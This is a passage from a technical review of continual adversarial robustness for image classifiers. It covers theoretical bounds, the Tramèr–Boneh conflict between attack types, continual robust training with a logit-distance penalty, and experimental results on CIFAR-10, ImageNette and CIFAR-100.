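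Applied to the updated model, the theorem still limits the loss on the old attack indirectly, to at most the loss on the new attack plus the bound. If both are low, the loss on the old attack is also low, whatever it was before the update. But to use this limit, the defender has to measure how far the old attack moves the updated model's logits, when they could just measure the loss on that attack directly.

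### The 2022 bound and its missing link

An earlier result tries to say something about an attack before anyone has seen it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call the attack space used in training the source and the one the attacker uses later the target. They require the target to contain the source. Their measure, variation, is the greatest distance between the model's features for any two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images. If the features are the logits, their Theorem 4.2 says in effect that

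loss on target − loss on source ≤ M₁ × (variation over the target)

A defender can meet the requirement by defining the target as the old and new attack spaces combined, which is also the setup in the experiments. Combining them is necessary when the new attack is a spatial warp, for example, because the space of spatial warps does not contain an ℓ2 ball. The left-hand side is then the increase in loss when an attacker gains a new option, and δ_unknown has to cover that increase. The 2025 theorem drops the requirement, so it can be used to compare any two attack spaces directly.

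Variation over the target attack can't be measured until that attack is known. The 2022 paper therefore assumes an expansion function, which converts variation over the source attack into an upper limit on variation over the target attack and works for every model in the class under consideration. If such a function exists, reducing variation over the source attack also lowers the limit for the target attack. The 2025 theorem has no equivalent, so it cannot by itself explain how training on one attack would help against another.

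Such a rule does not always exist. If the source space contains only the unaltered image, every model has zero variation over it, but some models vary a great deal over the target. Dai and colleagues prove that a simple multiple of the source variation is enough when both attacks are ℓp attacks and the feature extractor is linear and doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others. For neural networks, they offer measurements rather than a proof. In 315 saved copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, a fairly small multiple covered every case they plotted, but the plots included only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and another network could break the rule.

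The researchers warn that their bounds can be "quite loose" and may poorly predict loss under unforeseen attacks. Their baseline ResNet-18, trained only on ℓ2 attacks, classified 66.65% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under that attack, but only 0.76% when the attacker could also use a spatial warp. Any valid bound on the increase in that model's error must therefore be at least about 0.66.

### Comparing the model before and after an update

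Wang and colleagues address forgetting more directly. They consider a model that has trained on one attack and is about to train on a second, and ask how far its weights can move before the average robust loss over the two attacks rises. They approximate that average near the starting point by its slope and curvature:

change in average loss ≲ −G s cos ψ + ½ λ s²

Here s is the distance that the weights move, G is the steepness of the average loss at the start, and λ is its greatest curvature. The angle ψ lies between two directions, the one in which the average loss changes fastest and the one in which the loss on the new attack does. When the two attacks call for similar changes to the weights, ψ is small. The first term is then a gain that grows in proportion to s, while the second is a cost that grows with its square. The gain is larger as long as

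s < 2 G cos ψ / λ

With invented values of G = 0.5, cos ψ = 0.8 and λ = 10, the weights can safely move by up to 0.08. If the attacks conflict more and cos ψ falls to 0.2, the limit drops to 0.02. This is a reason to keep updates small, and to mix attacks during training so that the weights don't move far in one attack's direction.

The approximation holds only near the starting point, and the researchers describe the setting as simplified. The condition also only stops the average error from rising, but a defender who has promised to keep resisting old attacks needs to stop the error on those attacks from rising. The interim patch left the average error over the two attacks unchanged at 0.375, so the condition would have allowed it.

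### The best achievable error cannot fall

Even a defender with unlimited time and computing power cannot reduce union error below a certain limit, and new attacks can raise that limit but never lower it.

Let K be a set of attacks and K⁺ the same set with one more attack in it. The extra attack cannot lower the union error of a fixed model, but the defender can respond by choosing a different model, so the question is whether the best choice can do better than before. Let h* be the model with the lowest union error on K⁺. Then

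lowest error on K⁺ = L(h*, K⁺) ≥ L(h*, K) ≥ lowest error on K

The last step holds because h* is also a candidate for K, so its error on K cannot be lower than the best candidate's. The lowest achievable union error therefore stays the same or rises each time somebody discovers an attack. Extending the recovery window Δt helps a slow defender, but if this error ever exceeds δ_known, no defence algorithm can return to the strict bound, however long the window.

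The argument does not show that this will happen. Many new attacks may add little or nothing to the best model's error, and the lowest error could level off well below δ_known. The argument also applies only to a fixed collection of models, such as all networks of a given design, so a defender who moves to a larger design may do better. Dai and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest adding parameters as the set of attacks grows.

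Some limits apply to classifiers of any size, though. Suppose the only images are one cat and one dog, and they are equally common. Attack P can turn the cat image into a blurred picture z but does little to the dog. Attack Q can turn the dog image into the same z but does little to the cat. A classifier can be perfect against P alone by labeling z "cat", or against Q alone by labeling it "dog". When the attacker can use either attack, any label for z is wrong for one of the two originals, so union error is at least 0.5.

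### Two attacks that exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that the same conflict can arise between small changes of familiar types. Their task has two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p₀ and the opposite label otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and an average of η times the label, where η is small and shrinks as d grows.

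With p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, since its average is only 0.03 from zero. The sum of all 10,000 has an average of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore has two good sources of evidence, each fragile in a different way.

An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every number by up to 2η, here 0.06, can make all the weak features look like those of the opposite label but can hardly move the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker, whose changes across all the numbers may total 2, can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1. If this attacker changed the weak features instead, their sum of about 300 would change by only 2.

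| Classifier relies on | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under ℓ1 attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| The sum of the weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |

The proof shows that no way of combining the strong and weak features helps. Applying the ℓ∞ change to an input labelled +1 leaves the strong feature pointing to +1 but makes the weak ones point to −1. Applying the ℓ1 change to an input labelled −1 makes the strong feature point to +1 and leaves the weak ones pointing to −1. The two kinds of altered input have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so whenever a classifier gets one right it gets the other wrong. Its accuracies under the two changes therefore add up to exactly 100%. Since an attacker may have better changes available, average error is at least 0.5, and union error is at least as high as the average.

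This is the worst case of the previous argument for a defender with a δ_known of 0.30. While only the ℓ∞ attack is known, a model that uses the strong feature has an error of 0.05. Once the ℓ1 attack enters the knowledge set, no model can have an error below 0.50. A model that always answers +1 does as well as any other, and it would stay within a δ_unknown of 0.60 indefinitely, even though it misclassifies half of all unaltered inputs.

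Tramèr and Boneh prove almost the same result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. If the features form a grid, a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Average error is then at least 0.5 minus a term that shrinks as the number of possible positions for the strong feature grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

They caution that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data, so such failures may not be inevitable in practice. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 found a milder conflict. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks reached 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained only on ℓ1 attacks reached 66.2% against those. A network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image classified 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks. Robustness to both was therefore possible, with some loss of accuracy. The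 conflict can also be stronger in one direction than the other. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust model on one attack at a time, training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most weather, texture and warping attacks, while training on most of those tended to reduce ℓp robustness. The order in which attacks arrive may therefore affect how hard it is to restore robustness.

### Learning an attack space from its successes

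All of this assumes that the defender knows the formula for each attack. Adversarial resilience is a harder goal because the defender sees attacks but not their formulas. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) ask how many attacks a defender must see to learn to resist an attack space that nobody has described.

Their answer depends on the Littlestone dimension of the set of models the defender chooses from. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when at least one model in the set would have made none. Suppose each model is a cut-off point on a line, answering +1 on one side and −1 on the other, and there are 1,025 possible cut-offs. If the learner always predicts with the middle remaining cut-off, each mistake rules out at least half of those left, so it makes at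 most ten mistakes.

In the version closest to deployment, a real attacker studies the current model and alters incoming inputs. After each prediction, the defender learns the correct label and may update the model. Montasser and colleagues prove that, with a suitable learner, the total number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, whatever the attack space. The proof assumes only that some model labels every altered input correctly, so the order of the attacks doesn't matter. For the cut-offs, an attacker could switch from pixel changes to warps after a year and still succeed at most ten times in total.

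They also show that collecting more ordinary data can't reduce the count to zero. For every collection of models, there are data and attack spaces that force a minimum number of successful attacks, even on a learner that knows the distribution of unaltered inputs perfectly. With 1,025 cut-offs, the minimum is five. For a general collection, the proven minimum grows extremely slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of the Littlestone dimension, so there is still a wide gap between the lower and upper limits.

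In a second version, the defender queries an attack program before releasing the model. Given a model and a labelled example, the program either returns an allowed change to the example that fools the model or confirms that none exists. A simple method cycles through the training examples, updating the model after each failure, until the model resists every allowed change to every example. The number of queries this takes grows roughly with the square of the Littlestone dimension. Other methods need fewer training examples but may need exponentially more queries.

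These guarantees are far from present practice for several reasons, the first being that they can allow a huge or even unlimited number of mistakes. Even for cut-offs, the dimension grows without limit as the number of possible positions grows, so there is no finite guarantee for a cut-off that can fall anywhere on a continuous line. A network with ten million 32-bit weights is one of at most 2^320,000,000 possible models. Halving the candidates after each mistake therefore gives a limit of 320 million successful attacks, which is too high to be useful in practice.

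The second is the assumption that some model in the collection resists every attack, which fails in the example of Tramèr and Boneh. For such cases, Montasser and colleagues show that a learner with access to a perfect attack program can use a manageable number of queries to keep its error to at most about twice the lowest achievable. If the best possible union error were 0.20, the guarantee would be roughly 0.40, which is above a δ_known of 0.30. They can remove the factor of two only with a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

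A limit of ten successful attacks also doesn't restrict when they happen. An attacker can use five and keep the rest for later, so there is no date by which the defender is safe and nothing that corresponds to Δt. The deployment version also assumes that the correct label arrives after every attack, but getting that label is one of the hard parts of adversarial resilience. When the attack program is imperfect, as real ones are, the guarantee covers only future attacks by that same program. The researchers leave attackers that adapt over time as an open question in that setting.

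### Recent work on sequences

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) makes the opponent stronger by letting it also choose the original inputs and their labels. In each round, the learner sees an altered input and predicts its label, and the opponent then reveals the original and its label. When the learner knows the attack space, the smallest number of mistakes it can guarantee equals a new version of the Littlestone dimension. Much as in the cat and dog example, the opponent repeatedly finds two originals, one for each label, that it can turn into the same altered input, then reveals the one whose label the learner did not predict. The new dimension is the number of times the opponent can do this while leaving at least one model that would have been right in every round.

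If no model is always right, the learner makes about √(L × T) more mistakes than the best fixed model over T rounds, where L is the dimension. For L = 10 and T = 10,000, this is around 316 extra mistakes, or 3% of the inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ashkezari also covers a learner that knows only a list of possible attack spaces that includes the true one. The limit on mistakes then grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so the list can be long without raising the limit much. However, a defender can list only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

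Research on continual learning in general, where a model learns one task after another, has begun to produce bounds on forgetting. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) bounds expected forgetting by how much the trained model would change if a single training example, from the current task or an earlier one, were replaced. The analysis does not assume a particular network design or a bowl-shaped loss. Treating each attack type as a task would be a natural way to apply these results, but they would first have to be shown to hold for adversarial training, where the loss on each image comes from a search for the change to that image that raises the loss most.

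There still seems to be no theorem guaranteeing that, as the list of attack types grows, union error stays below one threshold during a recovery window and below a stricter threshold afterwards. Dai and colleagues also leave open whether, in theory, a defender should fine-tune on each new attack or retrain from scratch on all of them.

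## Image experiments in which the defender is given the new attack's formula

When the defender gets each new attack's formula on the day it is discovered, the main remaining problem is how to update the model. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested continual robust training (CRT), which they describe as the first defence designed specifically for CAR. CRT trains a model against the first known attack, then trains it a little further each time a new attack appears, instead of starting again.

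### First training and updates

Before deployment, the defender runs ordinary adversarial training on the initial attack and releases the result as h₀. Each time a new attack enters the knowledge set K(t), the defender resumes adversarial training from the current model's weights and releases the updated model. In the experiments, the first training lasts 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), while each update lasts 10 and changes the weights in much smaller steps.

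During an update, the defender knows several attacks and needs a rule for choosing which one to apply to each training image. Dai and colleagues compare three such rules.

- **Newest attack only.** Every image gets the attack that has just appeared. This is the rule behind the interim patch in the earlier example.
- **Worst attack for each image.** The trainer runs every known attack on every image and trains on whichever result has the highest loss. The cost grows with the number of known attacks.
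- **One sampled attack per batch.** Training handles images in small batches, and the trainer draws one attack at random for each batch. Attacks that the model currently handles badly come up more often.

The sampling rule comes from Croce and Hein, who proposed it in 2022 for ℓp attacks. Dai and colleagues extend it to any attack with a formula. The probability of drawing attack P is

p(P) = err(P) / Σ err(Q), summed over all attacks Q in K(t)

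where err(P) is a running average of the model's loss over recent batches that used P. Suppose the running averages are 0.6 for ℓ2 changes, 0.9 for a spatial warp and 1.5 for ℓ∞ changes. They add up to 3.0, so the next batch uses the ℓ2 attack with probability 20%, the warp with probability 30% and the ℓ∞ attack with probability 50%. If training then brings the ℓ∞ average down to 1.0, the total falls to 2.5 and the probabilities become 24%, 36% and 40%.

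Under this rule, an attack can keep a large share of the batches just because it is hard, even if further training on it achieves nothing. The bandit method of Wang, Wei and colleagues, described earlier, instead chooses attacks by how much recent training on them has helped.

The worst-attack and sampling rules both use replay, which means they include earlier attacks in the new training data. In most continual learning research, replay requires storing old examples. Here the defender only has to keep the old formulas, because applying them to the clean training images produces as many attacked examples as needed. Dai and colleagues therefore consider forgetting less of a limitation for CAR than for continual learning in general. Replay still takes computing time, which matters when Δt is short.

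### A penalty on how far an attack moves the logits

The second part of the method is a training penalty, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR). The theorem on logit distances, discussed in the previous section, suggested it, although the theorem doesn't prove that it works. For m training images, the penalty is

R(h) = (1/m) Σᵢ max over x′ in C(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

The penalty R is the furthest that the chosen attack can move an image's logits, averaged over the images. The trainer minimises L + λR, where L is the usual adversarial training loss and λ sets the penalty's strength.

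The change that moves the logits furthest may differ from the one that raises the loss most, so computing the penalty requires a separate search. For warps and colour shifts, the researchers reuse the attack's search but maximise the distance between logits instead of the loss. They take one step instead of ten to save time. During an update, the penalty uses whichever attack the rule has picked for that batch, so the computation it requires doesn't grow with the number of attacks.

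A version that needs less compute skips the search. It adds random noise to the image and penalises how far the logits move. One variant draws the noise from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2, and another draws it uniformly between −2 and 2. The uniform noise is far larger than any change the attacks in these experiments allow, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it would obscure the picture.

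Dai and colleagues also test a penalty on variation, the measure from their 2022 paper. They show that this penalty is always between one and two times the ALR penalty, so the two should behave similarly.

### Four attacks in sequence

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-28-10, a standard image network. The defender begins with the ℓ2 attack at strength 0.5 and then meets three more:

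- StAdv, which warps the picture by moving its pixels slightly
- the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255
- ReColor, which shifts the picture's colours

Training on the newest attack alone caused severe forgetting. The first model classified 69.70% of images correctly under the ℓ2 attack, but only 45.45% after an update on StAdv alone. With ALR in both the first training and the update, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%.

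Some of that loss might come from a real conflict between the attacks, like the one Tramèr and Boneh studied, and remembering the old attack better would not remove that part. The other results allow a rough split of the 24-point drop. An update with sampled attacks and no penalty reached 57.88% against ℓ2 and 54.27% against StAdv, while the update on StAdv alone reached 54.50% against StAdv. Replay therefore saved 12 points of ℓ2 accuracy while barely lowering accuracy against StAdv, so that half of the drop was forgetting. The other half looks more like conflict, since training from scratch on the worse of the two attacks for each image still only reached 58.65% against ℓ2. This split is uncertain, because *Exploring The Forgetting in Adversarial Training* reports forgetting within ordinary adversarial training, on four image datasets and for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

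The next update, which trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, restored ℓ2 accuracy to 70.53%, presumably because the two attacks are similar. But accuracy against StAdv, which the previous update had improved, fell from 54.50% to 11.17%. With ALR, it fell from 61.50% to 47.33%. After a third update, on ReColor alone, union accuracy over all four attacks was 2.49% without ALR and 19.20% with it. ALR slowed forgetting over the three updates, but not enough to replace replay.

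The version that Dai and colleagues favour combines ALR with sampled attacks. These are its accuracies, in per cent.

| Model | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union, known attacks | Union, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training, on ℓ2 | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 69.84 | 31.27 |
| After the StAdv update | 86.03 | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 55.83 | 15.29 |
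| After the ℓ∞ update | 86.57 | 67.99 | 61.55 | 36.59 | 72.16 | 35.68 | 35.52 |
| After the ReColor update | 87.62 | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 34.92 |

### The bounds these models could meet

Dai and colleagues don't choose values for δ_known, δ_unknown and Δt, but readers can use the table to calculate the tightest values that the method would have met.

δ_known has to cover the union error after every update. The highest is the last, 100% minus 34.92%, so δ_known would have to be about 0.65. The invented company in the earlier example set its strict bound at 0.30. This model would already have exceeded that slightly before any new attack appeared, with an error of 0.302 against ℓ2 alone.

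δ_unknown has to cover the union error at the moment each attack arrives. When the ℓ∞ attack arrives, the model in use classifies 15.36% of images correctly under it. Union accuracy over the three attacks then known can't be higher than that, and it can't be lower than the 15.29% for all four. The error is therefore about 0.85, and δ_unknown has to be at least as high.

The table below shows the results of the same calculation for the other methods. It gives a range where the published numbers don't determine the exact error.

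| Update method | Highest union error after an update | Highest union error when an attack arrives | Longest update, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 3.1 |
| Sampled attacks | 0.71 | 0.98–0.99 | 2.4 |
| Worst attack for each image | 0.65 | 0.98–0.99 | 8.5 |
| Newest attack only, with ALR | 0.81 | 0.79 | 4.2 |
| Sampled attacks, with ALR | 0.65 | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| Sampled attacks, with ALR, 25 epochs | 0.63 | 0.76–0.77 | 8.0 |

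The researchers' headline result is that ALR raises union accuracy over the four attacks by 5.48 points, from 29.44% to 34.92%, when attacks are sampled during training. Training on the worst attack for each image reached 36.02% without any penalty. For δ_known, then, sampling with ALR achieves roughly the same result as this slower method in less than half the time.

ALR's larger benefit is to δ_unknown. Without ALR, the first model classified 2.08% of images correctly under StAdv, so a defender would have had almost no protection between the attack's publication and the first update. With ALR, the first model classified 48.23% correctly, even though it had never trained on warped images.

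The error of 0.85 is partly due to the first update. Updating on StAdv repaired one weakness but more than halved the model's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, which had been 34.00%. Nobody had yet discovered the ℓ∞ attack, so CAR doesn't measure this loss until that attack enters K(t). Longer updates reduced the loss. After 25 epochs on ℓ2 and StAdv, the model kept 23.90% accuracy against ℓ∞.

All these errors could also be underestimates, depending on how thoroughly the researchers searched for successful attacks. For the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, they used AutoAttack, the field's usual test, which combines strong search procedures. For StAdv and ReColor, they used a single procedure with 20 steps.

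More training time would not have brought δ_known close to 0.30. Training from scratch on the worst of all four attacks for each image took about 61 hours and reached a union accuracy of 37.44%, equivalent to a δ_known of 0.63. Updating quickly gave a union accuracy 2.5 points lower. Most of the remaining error comes from the difficulty of making one network resist four different attacks, however the defender trains it.

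### The same attacks in another order

Dai and colleagues repeat the experiment with ℓ∞ as the first attack, followed by StAdv, ReColor and ℓ2. With sampled attacks and ALR, the union accuracies on known attacks are 51.49%, 44.47%, 40.82% and 38.24%. This defender could set δ_known at 0.62 instead of 0.65. Error on arrival is highest when StAdv appears, at between 0.65 and 0.70, compared with a high of 0.85 in the first order. Both sequences use the same attacks at the same strengths, so the order alone made a large difference to δ_unknown. The researchers treat the choice of the first attack as an open question.

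In this sequence, updating on new attacks also lowered the model's union accuracy over all four attacks. It was 44.03% after the first update, when the model had trained on only ℓ∞ and StAdv, and 38.24% after two further updates, when it had trained on all four. Union accuracy also fell on the other two datasets, ImageNette (ten classes of larger photographs) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

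| Dataset, with ℓ∞ first | Union accuracy over all four attacks after one update | After three updates |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.03% | 38.24% |
| ImageNette | 55.62% | 51.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.86% | 15.96% |

The same thing happened on all three datasets when each update lasted 25 epochs. A defender who had stopped after StAdv would have had a better model by CAR's measure. On CIFAR-10, the defender could then have set δ_known at 0.56.

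The sampling rule probably explains this decline. Union accuracy depends mostly on the hardest attack, which here is ℓ∞. If the running averages resemble the error rates in the final tests, ℓ∞ gets about 60% of the batches when the only other known attack is StAdv. When ReColor and ℓ2 are also known, its share falls to about 34%, and the trainer uses the other batches for attacks that the model already resists better. Sampling without the ALR penalty produced the same decline on all three datasets, so the penalty is unlikely to be the cause. When the model was instead trained on the worst attack for each image, union accuracy over the four attacks rose between the first and third updates on every dataset, for example from 40.96% to 41.48% on CIFAR-10.

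Defenders can avoid the problem by testing the current model on a new attack before deciding whether to change it. The CAR definition allows this because it limits the error of whatever model is in use and doesn't require an update. In the original order, the ReColor update lowered union accuracy from 35.52% to 34.92%, so it wasn't worth releasing either, at least for robustness. But that difference is small, and the tables don't show how much results vary between runs.

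### Separating the effects of the penalty

In the main experiment, the models with ALR used it in both initial training and the updates. Dai and colleagues ran further experiments to separate the effects of using it at each stage.

They first varied the penalty in the initial training and tested the models against the four attacks above and eight others, including simulated snow, elastic warps and a kaleidoscope pattern. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 models trained on only one attack, with union accuracy over all twelve in the last column.

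| Training attack | Penalty | Clean | Training attack | Average over twelve | Union over twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 91.08 | 70.02 | 44.25 | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 | ALR | 89.57 | 70.29 | 48.92 | 5.94 |
| ℓ2 | Even noise | 88.34 | 66.66 | 49.16 | 6.23 |
| ℓ∞ | None | 85.53 | 50.98 | 48.66 | 1.31 |
| ℓ∞ | ALR | 83.18 | 51.47 | 50.02 | 5.52 |
| ℓ∞ | Even noise | 78.04 | 40.59 | 51.63 | 8.36 |

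The noise and ALR penalties both help against unforeseen attacks. Noise helps slightly more and doesn't need a search, but it lowers accuracy on clean images and on the training attack. These losses are large for the ℓ∞ model, at 7.5 and 10.4 points. ALR keeps its accuracy on the training attack and loses less on clean images.

A model's accuracy against StAdv when the attack first appears depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. For a model trained on ℓ2, accuracy rose from 0.79% with no penalty to 4.29% with λ = 0.2 and 17.44% with λ = 0.5. The main experiment used λ = 1 for the first training, and that model reached 48.23%. The defender has to choose λ before the new attack exists, and a larger value may not be safe in general. The researchers report that the penalty often lowers accuracy against the snow attack. For a model whose first attack was StAdv, ALR with λ = 0.5 left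 average accuracy over the twelve attacks almost unchanged, at 34.11% compared with 34.24% without it.

On ImageNette, using ALR in the first training but not in the update also raised union accuracy after the update for most pairs of attacks. The noise penalties helped less consistently.

The update experiments used ImageNette models trained without a penalty, one for each of the twelve attacks. Each model was updated on each of the twelve, making 144 pairs. When both attacks in a pair were the same type, the new one had a larger budget. Every update used the sampling rule and was run both with and without a penalty. ALR raised union accuracy over the two attacks for most pairs, by as much as 8.66 points when the first attack was StAdv and the second was the kaleidoscope. Noise in the updates lowered union accuracy for many pairs, so a defender can use noise to save time in the first training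 but should drop it for updates.

These results give less support to the idea that ALR prevents forgetting. In the 144 pairs, ALR usually improved accuracy against the new attack, but its effect on accuracy against the first attack had no clear pattern. When the new attack was ℓ∞, accuracy against the first attack generally fell. The large reduction in forgetting in the main experiment came from updates on StAdv alone, starting from a model that had already been trained with ALR and was already fairly robust to StAdv. Such a model has less to learn from the update, which may be why it forgets less.

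The researchers also checked the mechanism that the theorem suggests. They updated an ℓ2-trained model on ℓ2 and StAdv for 25 epochs, and tracked both how far the attacks moved the logits and the gap between the union loss and the clean loss. The two rose and fell together, and ALR kept both lower. The gap still grew during training, with or without ALR. Both losses fell with ALR, the clean loss faster, while the union loss rose without it. The fall in union loss is better evidence that ALR helps than the smaller gap is, because a penalty that merely shrank the logits would also have narrowed the gap without improving the model.

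### Clean accuracy and the other datasets

The 2024 version of CAR also sets a bound, δ_c, on clean error. In the main CIFAR-10 sequence, ALR lowered the first model's clean accuracy from 91.17% to 89.43%, but after each update with sampled attacks, the models with ALR had clean accuracy 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than those without it. The worst clean error in that sequence was about 0.14, so δ_c would have to be at least that large. In the 144 ImageNette pairs, adding ALR to the updates tended to lower clean accuracy. Applying the penalty to the network's internal features instead of its logits lowers clean accuracy further. In the four-attack CIFAR-10 sequence, the strongest version of this raised union accuracy from 34.92% to 37.15% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.62% to 83.94%.

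The benefit of ALR is smaller on the other datasets. On ImageNette, with ResNet-18 as the network, adding ALR to sampled attacks raised union accuracy on known attacks by an average of 4.2 points per update when ℓ2 came first and 1.8 when ℓ∞ did, compared with 6.6 and 3.2 on CIFAR-10. The datasets differ more in how much accuracy a defender loses by updating an old model instead of training from scratch, and this loss is much larger on ImageNette than on CIFAR-10. Worst-case training from scratch on all four attacks reached 55.31% on ImageNette, while the sequence that began with ℓ2 ended 12.7 points below that and the one that began with ℓ∞ ended 3.4 points below.

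On CIFAR-100, Dai and colleagues conclude that ALR generally doesn't help. It raised union accuracy on known attacks in five of the six updates with sampled attacks, but by at most 2.6 points, and lowered it by 2.5 in the other. Clean accuracy fell every time, by up to 5.9 points. The sequence that began with ℓ2 finished at a union accuracy of 8.11%, so δ_known would have to be about 0.92. Even training from scratch, the best available method, reached only 18.74%, which is so low that the speed of recovery hardly matters. The researchers suggest that the dataset is too hard for robustness to several attacks, since accuracy on unaltered images is only about 60% to 70%.

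### Hours of training and the recovery window

With sampled attacks and ALR, the three CIFAR-10 updates took 3.47, 2.87 and 3.35 hours. Replaying the worst attack for each image took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours, because each new attack adds another for the trainer to run. In their ICML slides, Dai and colleagues describe the method as more than three times as fast as training from scratch at each step. This matches a comparison with the fastest way of training from scratch, which picks a random attack for each batch and took 10.9 to 12.4 hours. Worst-case training from scratch took many times longer than an update.

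The exact times are uncertain because the preprint's main text and appendix give different figures. The first training with ALR took 17.17 hours according to the main text and 11.15 according to the appendix. For worst-case training from scratch on all four attacks, the figures are 61.09 and 55.54. The researchers count the time for training from scratch only up to the best epoch, and may have applied that adjustment in one set of tables but not the other, but they don't explain the difference. The update times are the same in both places, so the estimate of about three hours is more reliable than the comparisons. The whole sequence, including the first training, took 26.86 hours by the main text's figures, or 20.84 with the appendix's figure for the first training.

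The three hours cover only training, but Δt must cover all the time from discovering an attack to releasing a repaired model. In that time, engineers have to understand the attack, write code that generates it efficiently enough for training, choose settings such as λ, test the repaired model against every known attack and deploy it. The experiment includes none of these steps, since it starts with working code for every attack and ends when training does.

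If those other tasks take days, a fast update has less of an advantage. A company with a seven-day recovery window could train from scratch for 61 hours and have more than four days left. This would improve union accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, but could improve it by as much as 12.7 points on ImageNette. The company might release a quick update first and replace it when the full training finishes. Fast updates matter more for models that take weeks to train, but these experiments don't include any such models.

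### Longer lists and larger networks

Four attacks tested in two orders are a small sample of what a defender might meet over several years. The 144 pairs cover more attack types, but each includes only one update. Forgetting and the decline caused by sampling could worsen over ten or twenty updates, or level off. Dai and colleagues would like a way to measure how similar a new attack is to the known ones, so that a defender could tell in advance whether a quick update would be enough.

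The results for each dataset also come from a single network whose size stays fixed as attacks accumulate. Other research has found that robust models need more capacity (roughly, more weights), so a larger network might have kept more of its robustness. The researchers' idea of adding parameters as attacks accumulate could use small modules called adapters.

A later paper, *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025), takes a similar approach. It argues that methods which replay old attacks or restrict changes to shared weights still forget, because the attacks are so diverse. Its network contains several sub-networks, called defence experts, and routers that choose and combine suitable experts for each input, so updates don't have to fit every attack into the same weights. However, the network has to choose the right experts without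 knowing which attack, if any, produced the input.

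## Image experiments with few examples or little memory of earlier attacks

Continual robust training needs working code for every attack, old and new. But a defender who finds an attack in a log of user uploads has only the altered images, of which there may be very few, and the attacker may have kept the method secret. *Continual Adversarial Defense* points out that waiting for more images lets more attacks succeed.

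Without a formula for the old attack, the defender needs the captured images to replay it when the next attack arrives. Storing them may take too much memory, or privacy law may forbid it, a difficulty that Zhou and Hua raise in *Defense without Forgetting*.

Researchers have tested several methods for defenders with few examples or little memory of earlier attacks. The strength of the evidence from each experiment depends on how different the attacks in the sequence were and whether the attacker could see the updated model.

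### New procedures and new attack spaces

A new procedure for searching an attack space changes much less than a new space does. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, changes pixel values by the full amount allowed, usually 8/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps within the same limit, so every image that FGSM can produce already lies within the space that PGD searches.

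A new procedure for searching the same space of changes can find one that an earlier search missed, but it doesn't alter robust error, which depends on the worst change in the space. In CAR, such a procedure therefore doesn't add to the knowledge set or start a recovery window. A spatial warp does start one, because it produces images that no ℓ∞ search could reach.

New attack procedures still matter in practice, because a model trained only on FGSM images may be weak elsewhere in the same space, and a better search will find that weakness. But a defender who had trained against the whole space would learn little from them.

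In 2025, Dai and colleagues objected that the attacks in *Continual Adversarial Defense* were all ℓ∞ attacks with different optimisation procedures. This is true of the paper's main experiment, but its latest version, from August 2025, also includes a sequence of attacks covering four types. The table shows whether each of the three methods in this section was tested on more than one type. ℓ0 attacks are limited in how many pixels they can change, but not in how much they can change each one.

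| Method | Attacks in the sequence | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo replay | Unaltered images, FGSM, PGD, in both directions | Mostly the procedure |
| Pseudo replay | Weak and strong PGD, in both orders | The budget |
| Continual Adversarial Defense | Nine ℓ∞ attacks | The procedure |
| Continual Adversarial Defense | Three ℓ∞, two ℓ2, two ℓ1 and two ℓ0 attacks | The type, three times |
| Defense routing | FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack, DeepFool | The procedure, and the type for CW and DeepFool |
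| Defense routing | Six ℓ∞ attacks and one that alters a few pixels | The procedure, some budgets, and the type once |
| Defense routing | ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | The type, twice |

CW and DeepFool don't quite fit the definition of an attack space, because they search for the smallest change that fools the model rather than the worst change within a fixed limit. None of the sequences includes a spatial warp or a colour shift.

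### Stand-ins for attacks that nobody kept

Zhou and Hua published their method in 2024, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. The defender has a full labelled training set for each new attack but keeps nothing from earlier attacks except the previous model. The method uses that model's outputs as a record of what it had learned.

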